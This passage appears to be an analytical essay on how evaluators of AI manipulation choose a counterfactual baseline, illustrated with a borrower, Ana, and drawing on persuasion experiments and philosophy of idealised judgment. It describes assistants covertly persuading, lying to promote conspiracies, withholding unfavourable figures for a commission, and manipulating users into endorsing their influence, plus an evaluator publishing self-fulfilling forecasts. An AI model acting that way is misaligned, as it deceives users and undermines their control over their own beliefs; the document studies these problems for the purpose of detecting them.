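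To produce these numbers, even a predictor with a perfect model of Ana would need to know which pages the search engine would have shown her and what her brother would have said. More data would help it estimate some things, such as how often she looks things up when a question goes unanswered, but her brother's opinion of his mortgage may not be recorded anywhere.

The obvious check is to withhold the reply from a random sample of users and ask them later what they believe. Hardly anyone will have called a bank after five minutes, but many will have after a month, so a "no message" baseline has to specify when beliefs are measured.

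Most experiments avoid this by keeping everything within one survey. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) randomly divided about 4,000 Americans into four groups. One group learned the actual rate of past inflation, one talked to an AI assistant about inflation for up to five minutes, one did both and one did neither. The last group received no message, which is rare in this literature, but its members went straight on to the next questions. In their policy experiments, Akbulut and colleagues did not let participants leave the browser window, because they might have discovered that the charities in the study were invented, but this also stopped them from doing what Ana would have done.

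Researchers can also give the comparison group something else to do. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* compares political conversations with a non-political one, which removes any effect of merely chatting with an AI. Each of these control groups shows what people believe under a slightly different condition, so a predictor that matches one group may be wrong about the others.

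Gorodnichenko and Heil's results also show that a test that measures only beliefs can miss an effect. Their assistant generally advised people to cut their spending, and this advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending. But the conversation did little to change people's uncertainty about inflation, their explanations of it or their understanding of economic concepts.

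### What a listener learns from silence

If Ana asks the assistant a question and it visibly fails to answer, she may draw a conclusion from that. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed, in separate papers, that an informed speaker may be unable to hide bad news by keeping quiet. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) summarises their result this way: the speaker reveals all the evidence if they can prove any true claim.

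Suppose the assistant's maker earns a commission whenever a user switches mortgage. The assistant has calculated how much Ana would save each year by switching, and she knows it has. As far as she can tell, £0, £300, £600 and £900 are equally likely. The assistant can show her the calculation or say nothing, but it can't fake the figure. Its maker has designed it to choose whichever option makes her expect to save more.

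With no information, Ana expects to save £450, the average of the four figures. If silence left her estimate at £450, the assistant would reveal £600 or £900 and hide £0 or £300. Ana can work this out, so silence should lower her estimate to £150. But then the assistant does better by revealing £300 than by hiding it. The only figure still worth hiding is £0, so Ana should conclude from silence that she would save nothing.

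Now suppose the assistant tells her, truthfully, that she would save £300. The reply lowered her estimate by £150 compared with never having had an assistant, but raised it by £300 compared with the assistant staying silent. Both baselines can naturally be described as "no message", but an evaluator would conclude that the reply discouraged her from switching if they used the first, and encouraged her if they used the second.

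The argument needs several conditions, and *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) describes two ways in which it can fail. If disclosure is costly, speakers whose news is not good enough to justify the cost will keep quiet. And if listeners are unsure whether the speaker knows anything, silence may just mean ignorance. Suppose the assistant has Ana's figure only half the time and can't prove when it doesn't. It now hides both £0 and £300, and her estimate after silence is

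(0.5 × £450 + 0.125 × £0 + 0.125 × £300) / 0.75 = £350

The first term covers the cases where the assistant has no figure, and 0.75 is the total probability of silence. The answer is consistent with the assistant's behaviour, since £300 is below £350 and so worth hiding, while £600 is above it and so not worth hiding.

| Alternative to hearing "£300" | Ana's expected saving | Effect of the reply |
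|---|---|---|
| No assistant | £450 | −£150 |
| Silence from an assistant that certainly has the figure | £0 | +£300 |
| Silence from an assistant that has the figure half the time | £350 | −£50 |

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple version of the game in a laboratory. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld the unfavourable, much as the theory predicts, but many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. A listener who infers nothing from silence keeps an estimate of £450, so Ana's estimate could be anywhere between £0 and £450 even when the assistant certainly has the figure.

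A better predictor would be useful here, because the answer depends largely on whether Ana knows about the commission and whether she would take silence for a fault in the app. An experiment could check the predictor's forecasts by randomly assigning people to hear the figure, to ask an assistant and get no answer, or to have no assistant at all. The difference between the last two groups is the average effect of silence.

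"No assistant" can also mean a world in which nobody has one. Withholding the assistant from a few thousand people would not show what they would believe in that world, because the friends, journalists and bank staff they turn to would still be using theirs. A predictor would have to extrapolate far beyond any feasible experiment.

### A different honest message

Data are easiest to get for the different-message baseline. A company can send one reply to a random half of its users and a different reply to the rest. The predictor then only has to forecast how people like Ana react to a text that people like her have read, without guessing how she would otherwise have spent her evening.

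Someone has to choose the comparison text, and the measured shift depends on that choice. With the neutral summary as the baseline, Ana's shift was 0.10. A web search might have led her to pages written mostly by lenders and left her at 0.68, for a shift of 0.02. Another company's assistant, which emphasizes the penalty for leaving a mortgage early, might have left her at 0.45. The shift would then be 0.25, and the assistant would fail the test it passed with the other two baselines. A company that could choose its own baseline would presumably choose the lenders' pages, because they give the smallest shift.

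The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues show how much the comparison can matter. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated a policy, divided an imaginary sum between two investment funds, or said which of two food supplements they preferred. They answered again after talking to the model or reading the cards. Among people who already leaned the way the model or cards were arguing, or were neutral, the researchers counted a belief as strengthened if it moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. Among people who leaned the other way, they counted a belief as flipped if it crossed the midpoint. These are the percentages implied by the study's counts:

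| | Cards | Model with a covert goal | Model also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Policy, strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Health, strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Finance, flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Policy, flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Health, flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Akbulut and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. The odds are the number of people whose belief strengthened divided by the number whose belief didn't, and the ratio is the odds for the model divided by the odds for the cards. For the model told to manipulate, the ratio was 4.76 in finance and 1.04 in health. The model therefore appears to have a large effect in finance and almost none in health, even though beliefs strengthened more often after the model in health (59%) than in finance (49%). Most of the contrast comes from the cards, after which beliefs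 strengthened in 17% of cases in finance and 58% in health.

The researchers acknowledge that the stronger cards may partly explain the difference. The health cards were supposedly reviews from a focus group, which may have been more appealing than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards or the summaries of Google results on the policy cards. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health, so the model may have been worse on that topic. A group that saw neither the cards nor the model would have helped separate these explanations, but the study had none.

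Variation within the conversations cannot replace another experiment. In the policy conversations, participants were less likely to change their beliefs when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it disparaged some group of people. But the model may have appealed to fear because a participant was already resisting, so this does not establish what the same participant would have believed after a calmer message. A predictor fitted to one country also would not necessarily work in another, since India differed significantly from Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

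Other studies have found that an effect can shrink or nearly vanish when the comparison is another message. Argyle and colleagues (2025) tested four kinds of persuasive AI, and all of them changed attitudes compared with a control group. But tailoring the message to the person, or letting them discuss it with the AI, had little more effect than a single generic message. Marketplace's *Can an AI chatbot change your political beliefs?* (2025) describes a study of 77,000 people in which some chatbots were 40–50% more successful than a static message. Those chatbots' measured effect would be about two thirds smaller if the baseline were the static message instead of no message.

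The measured shift also depends on who the other speaker is. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that language models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, with Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. So the same Grok reply could produce a positive shift compared with an advertisement and a negative one compared with Claude's reply. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares AI with people, including four world champion debaters. An assistant could seem harmless compared with a champion debater and still be far more persuasive than anyone Ana would otherwise have consulted.

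Despite these problems, this baseline can make a distinction that the other two miss. *Just the Facts* (2026) examines conversations in which an AI tries to talk people out of conspiracy theories. An AI that supplied relevant facts and counterarguments, with no instruction to persuade, reduced belief by 11.62 points, which was not detectably different from the effect of the persuasive version. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), models argued for conspiracy theories as well as against them. Models that were allowed to lie raised belief substantially, but telling them to give only accurate information greatly reduced this effect. Both the debunking and the promotion produce large shifts from earlier belief. When the baseline is an honest version of the same conversation, the debunking AI's shift is close to zero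 while most of the lying AI's shift remains, which is roughly the result many people would want from a test of manipulation.

But a neutral message is harder to produce than an accurate one. Frantzi and colleagues gave one version of GPT-4o no position to defend, and conversations with it still shifted opinions toward feminism. An evaluator that used this version as its neutral baseline would underestimate the influence of a chatbot arguing for feminism and overestimate that of one arguing against it. Averaging over replies written by several independent advisers could make the choice of baseline less arbitrary, though someone would still have to choose the advisers. A better predictor could forecast Ana's reaction to every proposed honest reply, but that would not settle which one the assistant should have given her.

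### Listeners who know that someone is watching

All three baselines assume that the evaluator itself does not affect Ana. But if she knows that a system predicts her beliefs and screens the assistant's replies, she may trust the assistant more or less than she otherwise would. In our earlier model of her (0.45 plus her trust times the pull of the message), her trust was 0.5. Her trust might rise to 0.8 if the screening reassures her, or fall to 0.2 if a warning alarms her.

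| Ana's trust | After the reply | After the summary | Shift from no message | Shift from the summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, after a warning | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5, as before | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 0.8, reassured | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

The reply is the same in every row, but compared with no message, it passes the 0.20 threshold only if she has been warned. The summary baseline moves from 0.51 to 0.69. A predictor trained on people who had never heard of the evaluator would get these numbers wrong. The protection would also have increased some of the influence it was meant to detect.

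Several experiments confirm that what people know about a speaker can change how much it influences them, although none tested an evaluator like this one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that telling participants they were talking to an AI made almost no difference, probably because 98–99% of them realised it anyway. A card that revealed what the chatbot would argue for, how it would argue, and that it had instructions to hide its goal halved the effect. Participants who saw this card also rated the conversation as more manipulative, although the chatbot was identical in every group and received no information about which card they had seen. People's sense of being manipulated is therefore a poor measure of what a message contains.

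Vaguer information can also make AI less persuasive. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a short note that ChatGPT was biased against the participant's party made it 28% less persuasive about economic misconceptions. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning that someone may have instructed an AI to persuade helped protect participants in two studies with 3,208 people in total. The live disclosures in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* also led participants to see the chatbot as less reliable, ethical and well-intentioned. If that distrust carried over to honest assistants, it would change the different-message baseline as well.

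Warnings do not always have much effect. In *Just the Facts*, an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 9.10 points even when participants knew it would try to persuade them, a reduction not detectably smaller than with the standard version. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate weakening, but a loss of more than half the effect is very unlikely. Perhaps strong evidence persuades people whatever they think of the speaker's motives. If so, a predictor would need to model how Ana's trust interacts with the content of each message, because a single correction for warned listeners would be wrong for some messages.

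If Ana knows that the evaluator blocks manipulative replies, a missing reply also suggests that the assistant tried to manipulate her. Since this assistant favours switching, she might then become more doubtful about switching, and her belief could drop below 0.45. Replies that get through may seem more credible because they passed.

Showing her a forecast can change the belief it is meant to predict. Suppose she would believe 0.45 without seeing a forecast, but 0.30 + 0.5f after seeing a forecast f. Publishing 0.45 would bring her to 0.525, making the forecast wrong. A published forecast of 0.60 would come true, but only because she had seen it. An evaluator designed only to match her later answers would therefore publish 0.60, even though she would otherwise have believed 0.45.

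Keeping the forecast private avoids this last difficulty. The others require better experiments, in which researchers assign the message and the knowledge of being protected separately, so that some people have both, some have only one and some have neither. The evaluator can then compare protected listeners who got the message with protected listeners who didn't. A predictor trained on those results would have to be updated as people got used to the system, since Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that even the effect of their disclosure might weaken with repeated exposure.

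### What an average establishes about one participant

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an unusually long experiment with 3,160 people, randomly assigned to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two groups used the chatbot without this modification, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers vary), equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points.

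The baseline here is a different assistant, so the study does not measure how much the ordinary chatbot influenced people over the eight weeks. But the comparison removes the effect of news during that period, which a comparison with earlier beliefs would have counted as influence.

An evaluator that looked only at effects would rate the open conversation as far more manipulative than the covert campaign. Many definitions imply the reverse. Carroll and colleagues, for example, describe covertness as one of the features that separate manipulation from persuasion. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments that assign people to openly persuasive chatbot conversations probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots can't force people into such conversations.

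The 1 point is also an average over people with different exposure, because the chatbot argued only when the subject arose. If one participant in ten brought it up, and the chatbot had no effect on the others, the average effect on those who did would be 10 points. The overall figure could therefore greatly understate the effect on a user who talks about economic policy every day.

The evaluator also can't tell from an average why a particular person changed their mind. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of the people with the ordinary chatbot had switched sides on the policy by the end, compared with 11% in the covert group and 31% after the open conversation. By Tian and Pearl's limits, if someone switched after the open conversation, the probability that they would not have switched without it is at least 21/31, or 68%. For someone who switched in the covert group, the probability could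 be anywhere from 1/11, or 9%, to 100%. So the evaluator could say with some confidence that the open conversation changed the first person's mind, but almost nothing about whether the covert chatbot changed the second person's.

Chatbots can also push people in opposite directions, which an average would hide. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), people discussed defence spending with chatbots that argued for increasing or decreasing it. A third of conservatives moved further from the position of the chatbot arguing for a decrease, and over half of liberals moved further from the position of the one arguing for an increase. These are changes from earlier beliefs, so some of those people might have moved without talking to a chatbot.

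## Baselines no one can observe: full information and later endorsement

Researchers can't set up a control group for the last two baselines because both compare Ana with someone who has never existed. Nobody knows every relevant fact about a mortgage or later understands completely how a conversation influenced them.

### Why idealise the listener at all

The earlier-belief baseline makes even good teaching look suspicious. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that beneficial influence may be the main reason to have educational assistants and therapy chatbots. The full-information baseline allows this kind of influence. The assistant's reply moved Ana from 0.40 to 0.70, close to the 0.75 she would believe if she knew everything relevant.

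Philosophers have used idealised people mostly to explain what is good for someone. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, imagines a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible. Marrying him would not benefit her, so many philosophers look to what she would want if fully informed. Eliezer Yudkowsky made a related proposal in 2004, coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI would act on roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly.

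The subtraction we have been using doesn't quite express this idea. Suppose a brief, accurate remark had moved Ana from 0.40 to 0.50. She would still be 0.25 below the informed baseline of 0.75, so an evaluator that counts differences in either direction would flag the remark as manipulative, even though it moved her closer to the baseline. The evaluator should instead compare her distance from the baseline before and after the message. But this test detects only messages that lead people away from the informed view, so it would also pass an invented deadline that frightened her into moving to 0.70.

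### Choosing the facts

If "every relevant fact" includes whether switching will save Ana money, her fully informed credence is 1 or 0, and the test only compares her belief with the truth. Her fully informed credence can be 0.75 only if someone has excluded facts about the future.

Facts that somebody already knows are harder to classify. Suppose the new lender secretly plans to raise its rates next month, and Ana's credence would be 0.20 if she knew. An honest assistant that had no way of finding out would have left her credence 0.50 too high. The evaluator could restrict the baseline to facts the assistant could have discovered, which seems right for judging a message. Someone must then decide how hard the assistant should have looked.

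Definitions of manipulation leave the same choice open. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some theorists say that a manipulator tries to induce a state of mind that the manipulator considers faulty, while others say the state must be objectively faulty. An assistant that sincerely relied on a wrong rate table would not count as manipulative under the first definition but might under the second.

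### The order of the evidence

An ideal Bayesian is someone who revises her credences exactly as probability theory requires. Suppose Ana is one, and that only two facts matter. The new mortgage has a low interest rate, which is nine times as likely if switching saves money as if it doesn't. Her present mortgage also has an exit fee, which is half as likely if switching saves money. Her starting credence of 0.40 corresponds to odds of 2 to 3, and she multiplies these odds by the strength of each fact:

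2/3 × 9 × 1/2 = 3, or odds of 3 to 1, which is a credence of 0.75

The order can't matter, because 9 × 1/2 equals 1/2 × 9. If the facts were related, the strength of the second would depend on the first, but the product would still be the same in either order.

Now suppose she reasons less ideally. The interest rate makes her think of 0.90 and the exit fee makes her think of 0.30, and each time she moves halfway from her current credence to the new number. If she hears about the interest rate first, she goes from 0.40 to 0.65 and then to 0.475. If she hears about the fee first, she goes from 0.40 to 0.35 and then to 0.625.

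| Kind of listener | Order of the facts | Fully informed credence | Shift, given 0.70 after the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal Bayesian | Either | 0.75 | −0.05 |
| Moves halfway each time | Interest rate, then fee | 0.475 | +0.225 |
| Moves halfway each time | Fee, then interest rate | 0.625 | +0.075 |

With a threshold of 0.20, the assistant counts as having manipulated the second kind of listener only if the imaginary briefing would have ended with the fee. A longer briefing would not remove this dependence on order, because the last fact she hears always has a weight of one half, the one before it a quarter, and so on. After a thousand facts, her credence would still depend almost entirely on the last few. The evaluator could average over every possible order, but that is another choice, and the average would not correspond to any briefing that someone could receive.

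Ideal Bayesians can also disagree. A neighbour who started at 0.10 would end at 0.33 after learning the same two facts. Ana's 0.40 might come from a misleading advertisement she saw last month. The evaluator would then have to decide whether her idealised version should start at 0.40.

### How much of Ana to keep

Ana also has to understand the information. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, describes how these requirements accumulate in theories of well-being. To choose well between two films, a person needs facts about both, the ability to understand those facts, and knowledge of how each film would affect her, which she may get only by watching them. The informed self therefore has abilities and experiences that the original person lacks. In Shemmer's example, an uneducated labourer's informed self has learned to enjoy proving theorems. That self's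 wish to work on a hard mathematical problem is little evidence of what would be a good life for the labourer.

With beliefs, the predictor must decide which of Ana's habits of reasoning her informed version keeps. Say she trusts her brother too much and panics at long tables of figures. If her informed version still has these weaknesses, a message that exploits them may lead Ana to the same belief her informed version would hold, and so pass the test. If the predictor removes every weakness, the informed version shares little with Ana except her starting credence, and the evaluator could just ask a good forecaster about the mortgage. As a compromise, the predictor could remove only the habits Ana would disown on reflection. But it would then have to predict what she would disown, which brings in a version of the endorsement baseline.

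### Sobel's and Rosati's objections

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the full-information approach is unworkable for well-being. The informed person can compare the lives open to her only if she knows what each is like from the inside. *Against utilitarianism*, a post by Gwern on the forum LessWrong, reconstructs the argument in two versions. If she lives the lives one after another and remembers them all, she won't experience the later ones as an ordinary person would. If she forgets each life before the next, her judgements at different times may conflict, and we need a way to decide which one counts.

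This objection is weak for Ana's belief about her mortgage, because she can learn what an interest rate is without experiencing it. It is stronger for beliefs about experiences, such as whether she would be happy as a parent, because becoming a parent may change how she judges happiness.

Even for well-being, Sobel's argument has reasonable replies. Gwern argues that it depends on requiring the informed judge never to make a mistake, a standard that no moral theory could meet. Sobel himself later became more optimistic. According to Bramble's review of Sobel's book *From Valuing to Value* (2016), Sobel now suggests that comparing possible futures in pairs may be enough, without holding all of them in mind at once. Bramble doubts that such comparisons would add up to a reasonably detailed ranking.

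One of the two objections Connie Rosati made in 1995, according to Norlin's (1995) review of her article, is that a person may not care what her informed self wants for her. For example, her informed self needs empathy to understand how her bluntness hurts her friends. If the person herself has no empathy, the advice may move her no more than the wishes of an imaginary chocolate-loving self would move someone who hates chocolate. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's motives include her ideals about what kind of person to be, and these may give her a reason to listen.

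The reply is simpler for beliefs, because if Ana learned that a better-informed version of herself put the chance of saving money at 0.75, she would normally have good reason to move towards 0.75, whatever she cared about. An argument by David Enoch, quoted in a reader's comment on Gwern's post, helps explain the difference. Checking a watch's batteries makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch reads. If the reading determined the time, better batteries couldn't make the watch more accurate. Enoch uses this against philosophers who think that our attitudes determine what is valuable but still want to idealise those attitudes. Whether switching saves money doesn't depend on what Ana thinks, so there is an obvious reason to idealise her belief, which is to make it more accurate.

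Rosati's other objection is that the informed self is incoherent. Fully appreciating a life of sympathetic attention to others requires a different character from fully appreciating a life of resolute obtuseness. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that they had no stable personality with which to prefer one. Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such a person is very hard to imagine, and that a weaker requirement, such as knowing everything the person is capable of knowing, might avoid her objections.

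A milder form of the problem does affect beliefs. Shemmer imagines an informed self who undergoes a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require. Economic evidence might likewise allow a well-read Ana to join either a school that expects interest rates to rise or one that expects them to fall, and her choice might depend on which teacher she met first. Ana has no particular reason to defer to one of these informed selves over the other, and a predictor would have to report both.

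### Where the data run out

No training record contains a fully informed person, which is also why Carroll and colleagues set aside their omniscient user in 2022. A predictor has to extrapolate from people who knew a little more than others. Using a digital twin that knows far more than the person it simulates, like the twins that almost always gave the right number of African countries, may not solve this problem. The twin's answer would reflect what the language model has learned from the facts, which could be quite different from what Ana would conclude from them.

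Experts are the nearest thing to fully informed people. A panel of independent mortgage advisers could show whether 0.75 is a sensible conclusion from the evidence. But advisers differ from Ana in many ways besides their knowledge, including whatever led them into the profession, so their agreement would not show how she would respond to the same facts.

Researchers could randomly assign borrowers like Ana to spend no time, one hour or ten hours with a neutral adviser who gives them evidence. Suppose the groups' average credences are 0.45, 0.60 and 0.68. Forecasting the ten-hour average is much easier than forecasting what borrowers would believe with full information, so an error there would count against a predictor. Even a predictor that gets the average right may be wrong about the full-information endpoint, because the decisive fact might take a hundred hours to understand. The researchers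 could also give different groups the evidence in different orders. If the groups' credences converged as they learned more, that would be some evidence that a single endpoint exists.

Deliberative polls, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, add discussion. A random sample of citizens answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing material, talks in moderated groups, questions experts and then answers again. The poll measures what ordinary people think after reflecting in much better conditions than usual. It doesn't separate the effect of the information from participants' influence on each other, and the organisers still choose the briefing. Like the experiment with advisers, it gives an average, so it can't confirm a figure for one person.

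If Ana were an ideal Bayesian, the predictor would be applying a specification, because 0.75 follows by arithmetic once somebody has listed the facts, how strongly each one counts as evidence, and her starting credence. What the real Ana would conclude after a particular briefing is closer to an ordinary fact, though it may be as indeterminate as other counterfactuals. A superhuman predictor might estimate it well for a ten-hour briefing. But the evaluator would still have to choose the briefing, and "full information" doesn't specify which one.

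### Asking Ana later

Later endorsement seems to avoid these problems by letting Ana decide for herself. It also allows for differences between people, since one borrower may be grateful for a blunt warning that another resents.

Her answer will depend on when she is asked. If interest rates fall in spring and rise in autumn, she may approve of the assistant's influence in May and regret it in November, although the conversation has not changed. Her answer will also depend on what she is asked to endorse. She might be glad she switched and still object to an invented deadline that persuaded her.

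Her verdict depends even more on what she knows. She may say she is happy with the advice, then change her mind after learning that the assistant's maker earned a commission. To judge the reply's influence properly, she would also need to know what she would have believed without it. That is the no-message baseline, which somebody would have to compute first. Her own guess would be a poor substitute, given how badly people estimated such effects in Graham and Coppock's surveys. If the predictor supplies the baseline and gets it wrong, the error could change her verdict, and she would have no way to notice.

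A message that persuades a listener can also make the listener approve of having been persuaded. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any requests she later makes for junk food. The assistant's designers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, so it soothes her worries about her health, which works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up truly satisfied with her unhealthy diet and endorses the assistant's influence, which would have horrified her at the start.

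Carroll and colleagues make the point more formally with Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. The original Bob rates being shown them at −100, while the converted Bob rates it at +100. If only the final Bob's opinion counts, the AI should convert him immediately. They compare this to the standard way of training chatbots on human ratings. People rate a reply after reading it, so training may reward a chatbot for flattering them or hiding information.

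### Approving of a view one never held

Psychologists have studied something similar to Alice and Bob's case in real people. In experiments on choice blindness, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then secretly presented the other face as their choice. Most people didn't notice, and many explained why they had preferred the face they had rejected.

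In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) did this with politics. During Sweden's 2010 election campaign, they had voters rate 12 statements on which the left and right coalitions disagreed, such as whether to raise petrol taxes. For 113 of the 160 people in the analysis, an experimenter used sleight of hand to cover their answers with a sheet of answers that supported the other side. This altered an average of 6.8 answers per person. When the experimenter asked people to explain some of the altered answers, they corrected only 22% of them.

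The experimenter then added up which coalition the answers favoured. For 92% of the manipulated group, the total contradicted their original position, and all of these people accepted the total as their own. Their voting intentions moved 15.9 points towards the false total on a 100-point scale, compared with 1.7 points towards the true total in the control group. One in ten switched from one coalition to the other. Hall and colleagues emphasise that 48% were open to changing sides, but this figure includes 12% who were undecided both before and after.

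Some of these changes last. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, had 140 people mark their agreement with 12 statements on a tablet. The experimenter then went over four of the answers with them, two of which the software had moved to the opposite side of the scale. People could change any answer, and they corrected 48% of the altered ones. They rated the same statements again a few minutes later and about a week later. A second study repeated this with 232 people, who corrected 50%. The table gives the percentage of answers that had crossed the midpoint of the scale since the first rating:

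| | First study, minutes later | First study, a week later | Second study, minutes later | Second study, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered and accepted | 73% | 41% | 67% | 47% |
| Altered but corrected | 10% | 10% | 6% | 8% |
| Not altered | 11% | 12% | 13% | 17% |

The first row exaggerates the effect, because people were more likely to accept an alteration when they had been less confident to begin with. It is fairer to compare all the altered answers with the unaltered ones, since the software chose at random which to alter. By that measure, the trick moved attitudes by about 13 points out of 100 within minutes and 5 points after a week in the first study, and by 12 and 7 points in the second.

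Half of the participants also had to give reasons for their supposed answers. Among those who accepted an alteration, giving reasons was associated with a further shift of about 10 points. Across all altered answers, including the corrected ones, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Still, an evaluator that asks Ana to justify her new belief before she endorses it may strengthen it.

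These people's original answers seem to have reflected real opinions, though many may have been weakly held. Riksbankens Jubileumsfond's *How to change the opinion on opinion change*, a report on a related research project, argues that random answers would not produce changes that persist. The unaltered answers also stayed almost exactly where they were on average.

These choice blindness experiments gave people false information about their own answers, so the results can't establish how often people would approve of a chatbot's persuasion. Both teams also revealed the trick only after their last measurement, so the results don't show whether people would keep their new views after learning the truth. They are still a good reason not to trust Ana's approval when she doesn't know how the assistant influenced her.

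### Asking in advance, or asking both

An obvious fix is to ask Ana before the conversation, when the assistant has not yet influenced her. People have opinions about how their minds should change. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) calls these preference-change preferences, and argues that people generally welcome changes that come from seeking out knowledge or experience, whereas manipulation happens without their permission.

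But the earlier self can be the one who is mistaken. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, he will ask the AI to keep him that way, and an AI that obeys will pull him back whenever he begins to doubt. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Their example of Derek, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, has a different problem. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, so he approves beforehand of an assistant motivating him to become one, but he will hate being a poet.

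Requiring approval from both selves would protect Alice and Derek. Carroll and colleagues' stricter rule lets an AI influence someone only if every version of that person the AI could bring about would consider the result at least as good as if the AI had done nothing. In Bob's case, the rule would allow the AI only to do nothing, because his two selves disagree completely. It would also stop an AI from helping a Bob who already believed in conspiracies, since the believer would veto the help.

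Ana's earlier and later selves may agree more easily about methods than about conclusions. In advance, she could allow the assistant to show her any accurate figure and forbid it to invent deadlines, without knowing what she will end up believing. Her later self might well accept the same terms. An evaluator could enforce them by checking the assistant's replies for accuracy, without computing a counterfactual belief, but this would test the assistant's methods rather than its effects on her beliefs.

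The evaluator would also have to keep Ana's original answers where the assistant can't alter them. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI responses, then sometimes showed them the rejected response as if they had chosen it. They didn't notice the switch in 91% of 200 cases. Ana might also accept an altered record of what she had agreed to.

If the evaluator fixes the date, the question and what Ana will have learned by then, her answer next year will be observable. A superhuman predictor could forecast it, and anybody could check the forecast by asking her. It is harder to determine what she would say if she fully understood the influence, because that understanding includes counterfactuals nobody can confirm. A forecast of either answer can't establish that the answer should outweigh what she said before the influence. The evaluator's designer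 has to decide that or let Ana decide, and letting her decide still requires choosing whether to rely on her judgment from before the influence or after it.

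## When equally accurate user models give different verdicts

Once an evaluator's designer has settled on a baseline, somebody still has to choose a user model. Take the no-message baseline, and say that it means what Ana would have believed the next morning if the assistant had not replied. Three user models fit everything on record about her equally well, including the 0.70 she reported after the reply, but they make different assumptions about how she would have spent the evening:

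| What the model assumes Ana would have done | No-message credence | Shift, given 0.70 after the message |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly forgotten the question | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Rung her bank | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Searched the web and read lenders' pages | 0.68 | 0.02 |

With a threshold of 0.15, only the model in the top row flags the reply as manipulative. (The 0.20 we used earlier gives the same verdicts.)

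The models also differ about how much Ana trusts the assistant. Under our earlier rule, her credence is what she would think on her own plus 0.5 times her trust, so her trust must be 0.50, 0.24 or 0.04, depending on the model, to bring her to 0.70. Nothing she has said or done so far shows whether she is fairly receptive to the assistant or almost indifferent to it.

### Where the spread comes from

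Some uncertainty would remain even with a perfect model of Ana, because her belief might have depended on outside events, such as a friend's phone call. Studying more borrowers would show how common each outcome is, but only records of what was about to happen that evening could narrow the range of outcomes for her.

Limited data adds to the uncertainty, but collecting more data reduces this part of it. If the no-message credences of borrowers like Ana have a standard deviation of 0.15, an average based on 25 such borrowers will typically be off by about 0.03, and one based on 2,500 by about 0.003.

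The gap between 0.45 and 0.68 instead comes from the models' different assumptions. More records of the same type won't help choose between the models if all three keep fitting equally well. Data from an experiment that withholds the reply from some borrowers might help.

Anyone who builds a user model from a language model makes many such assumptions, often without much reason to prefer one to another. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, simulated 85 real people's answers to two psychological questionnaires in 252 ways. The versions differed in the language model, its settings, how much demographic information it received, and whether the questions came together or one at a time. Versions that did well on one measure, such as ranking the participants correctly, often did badly on another. Cummins then repeated a published simulation with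 66 alternative set-ups, and the correlation between patterns in the simulated and human data ranged from 0.23 to 0.84.

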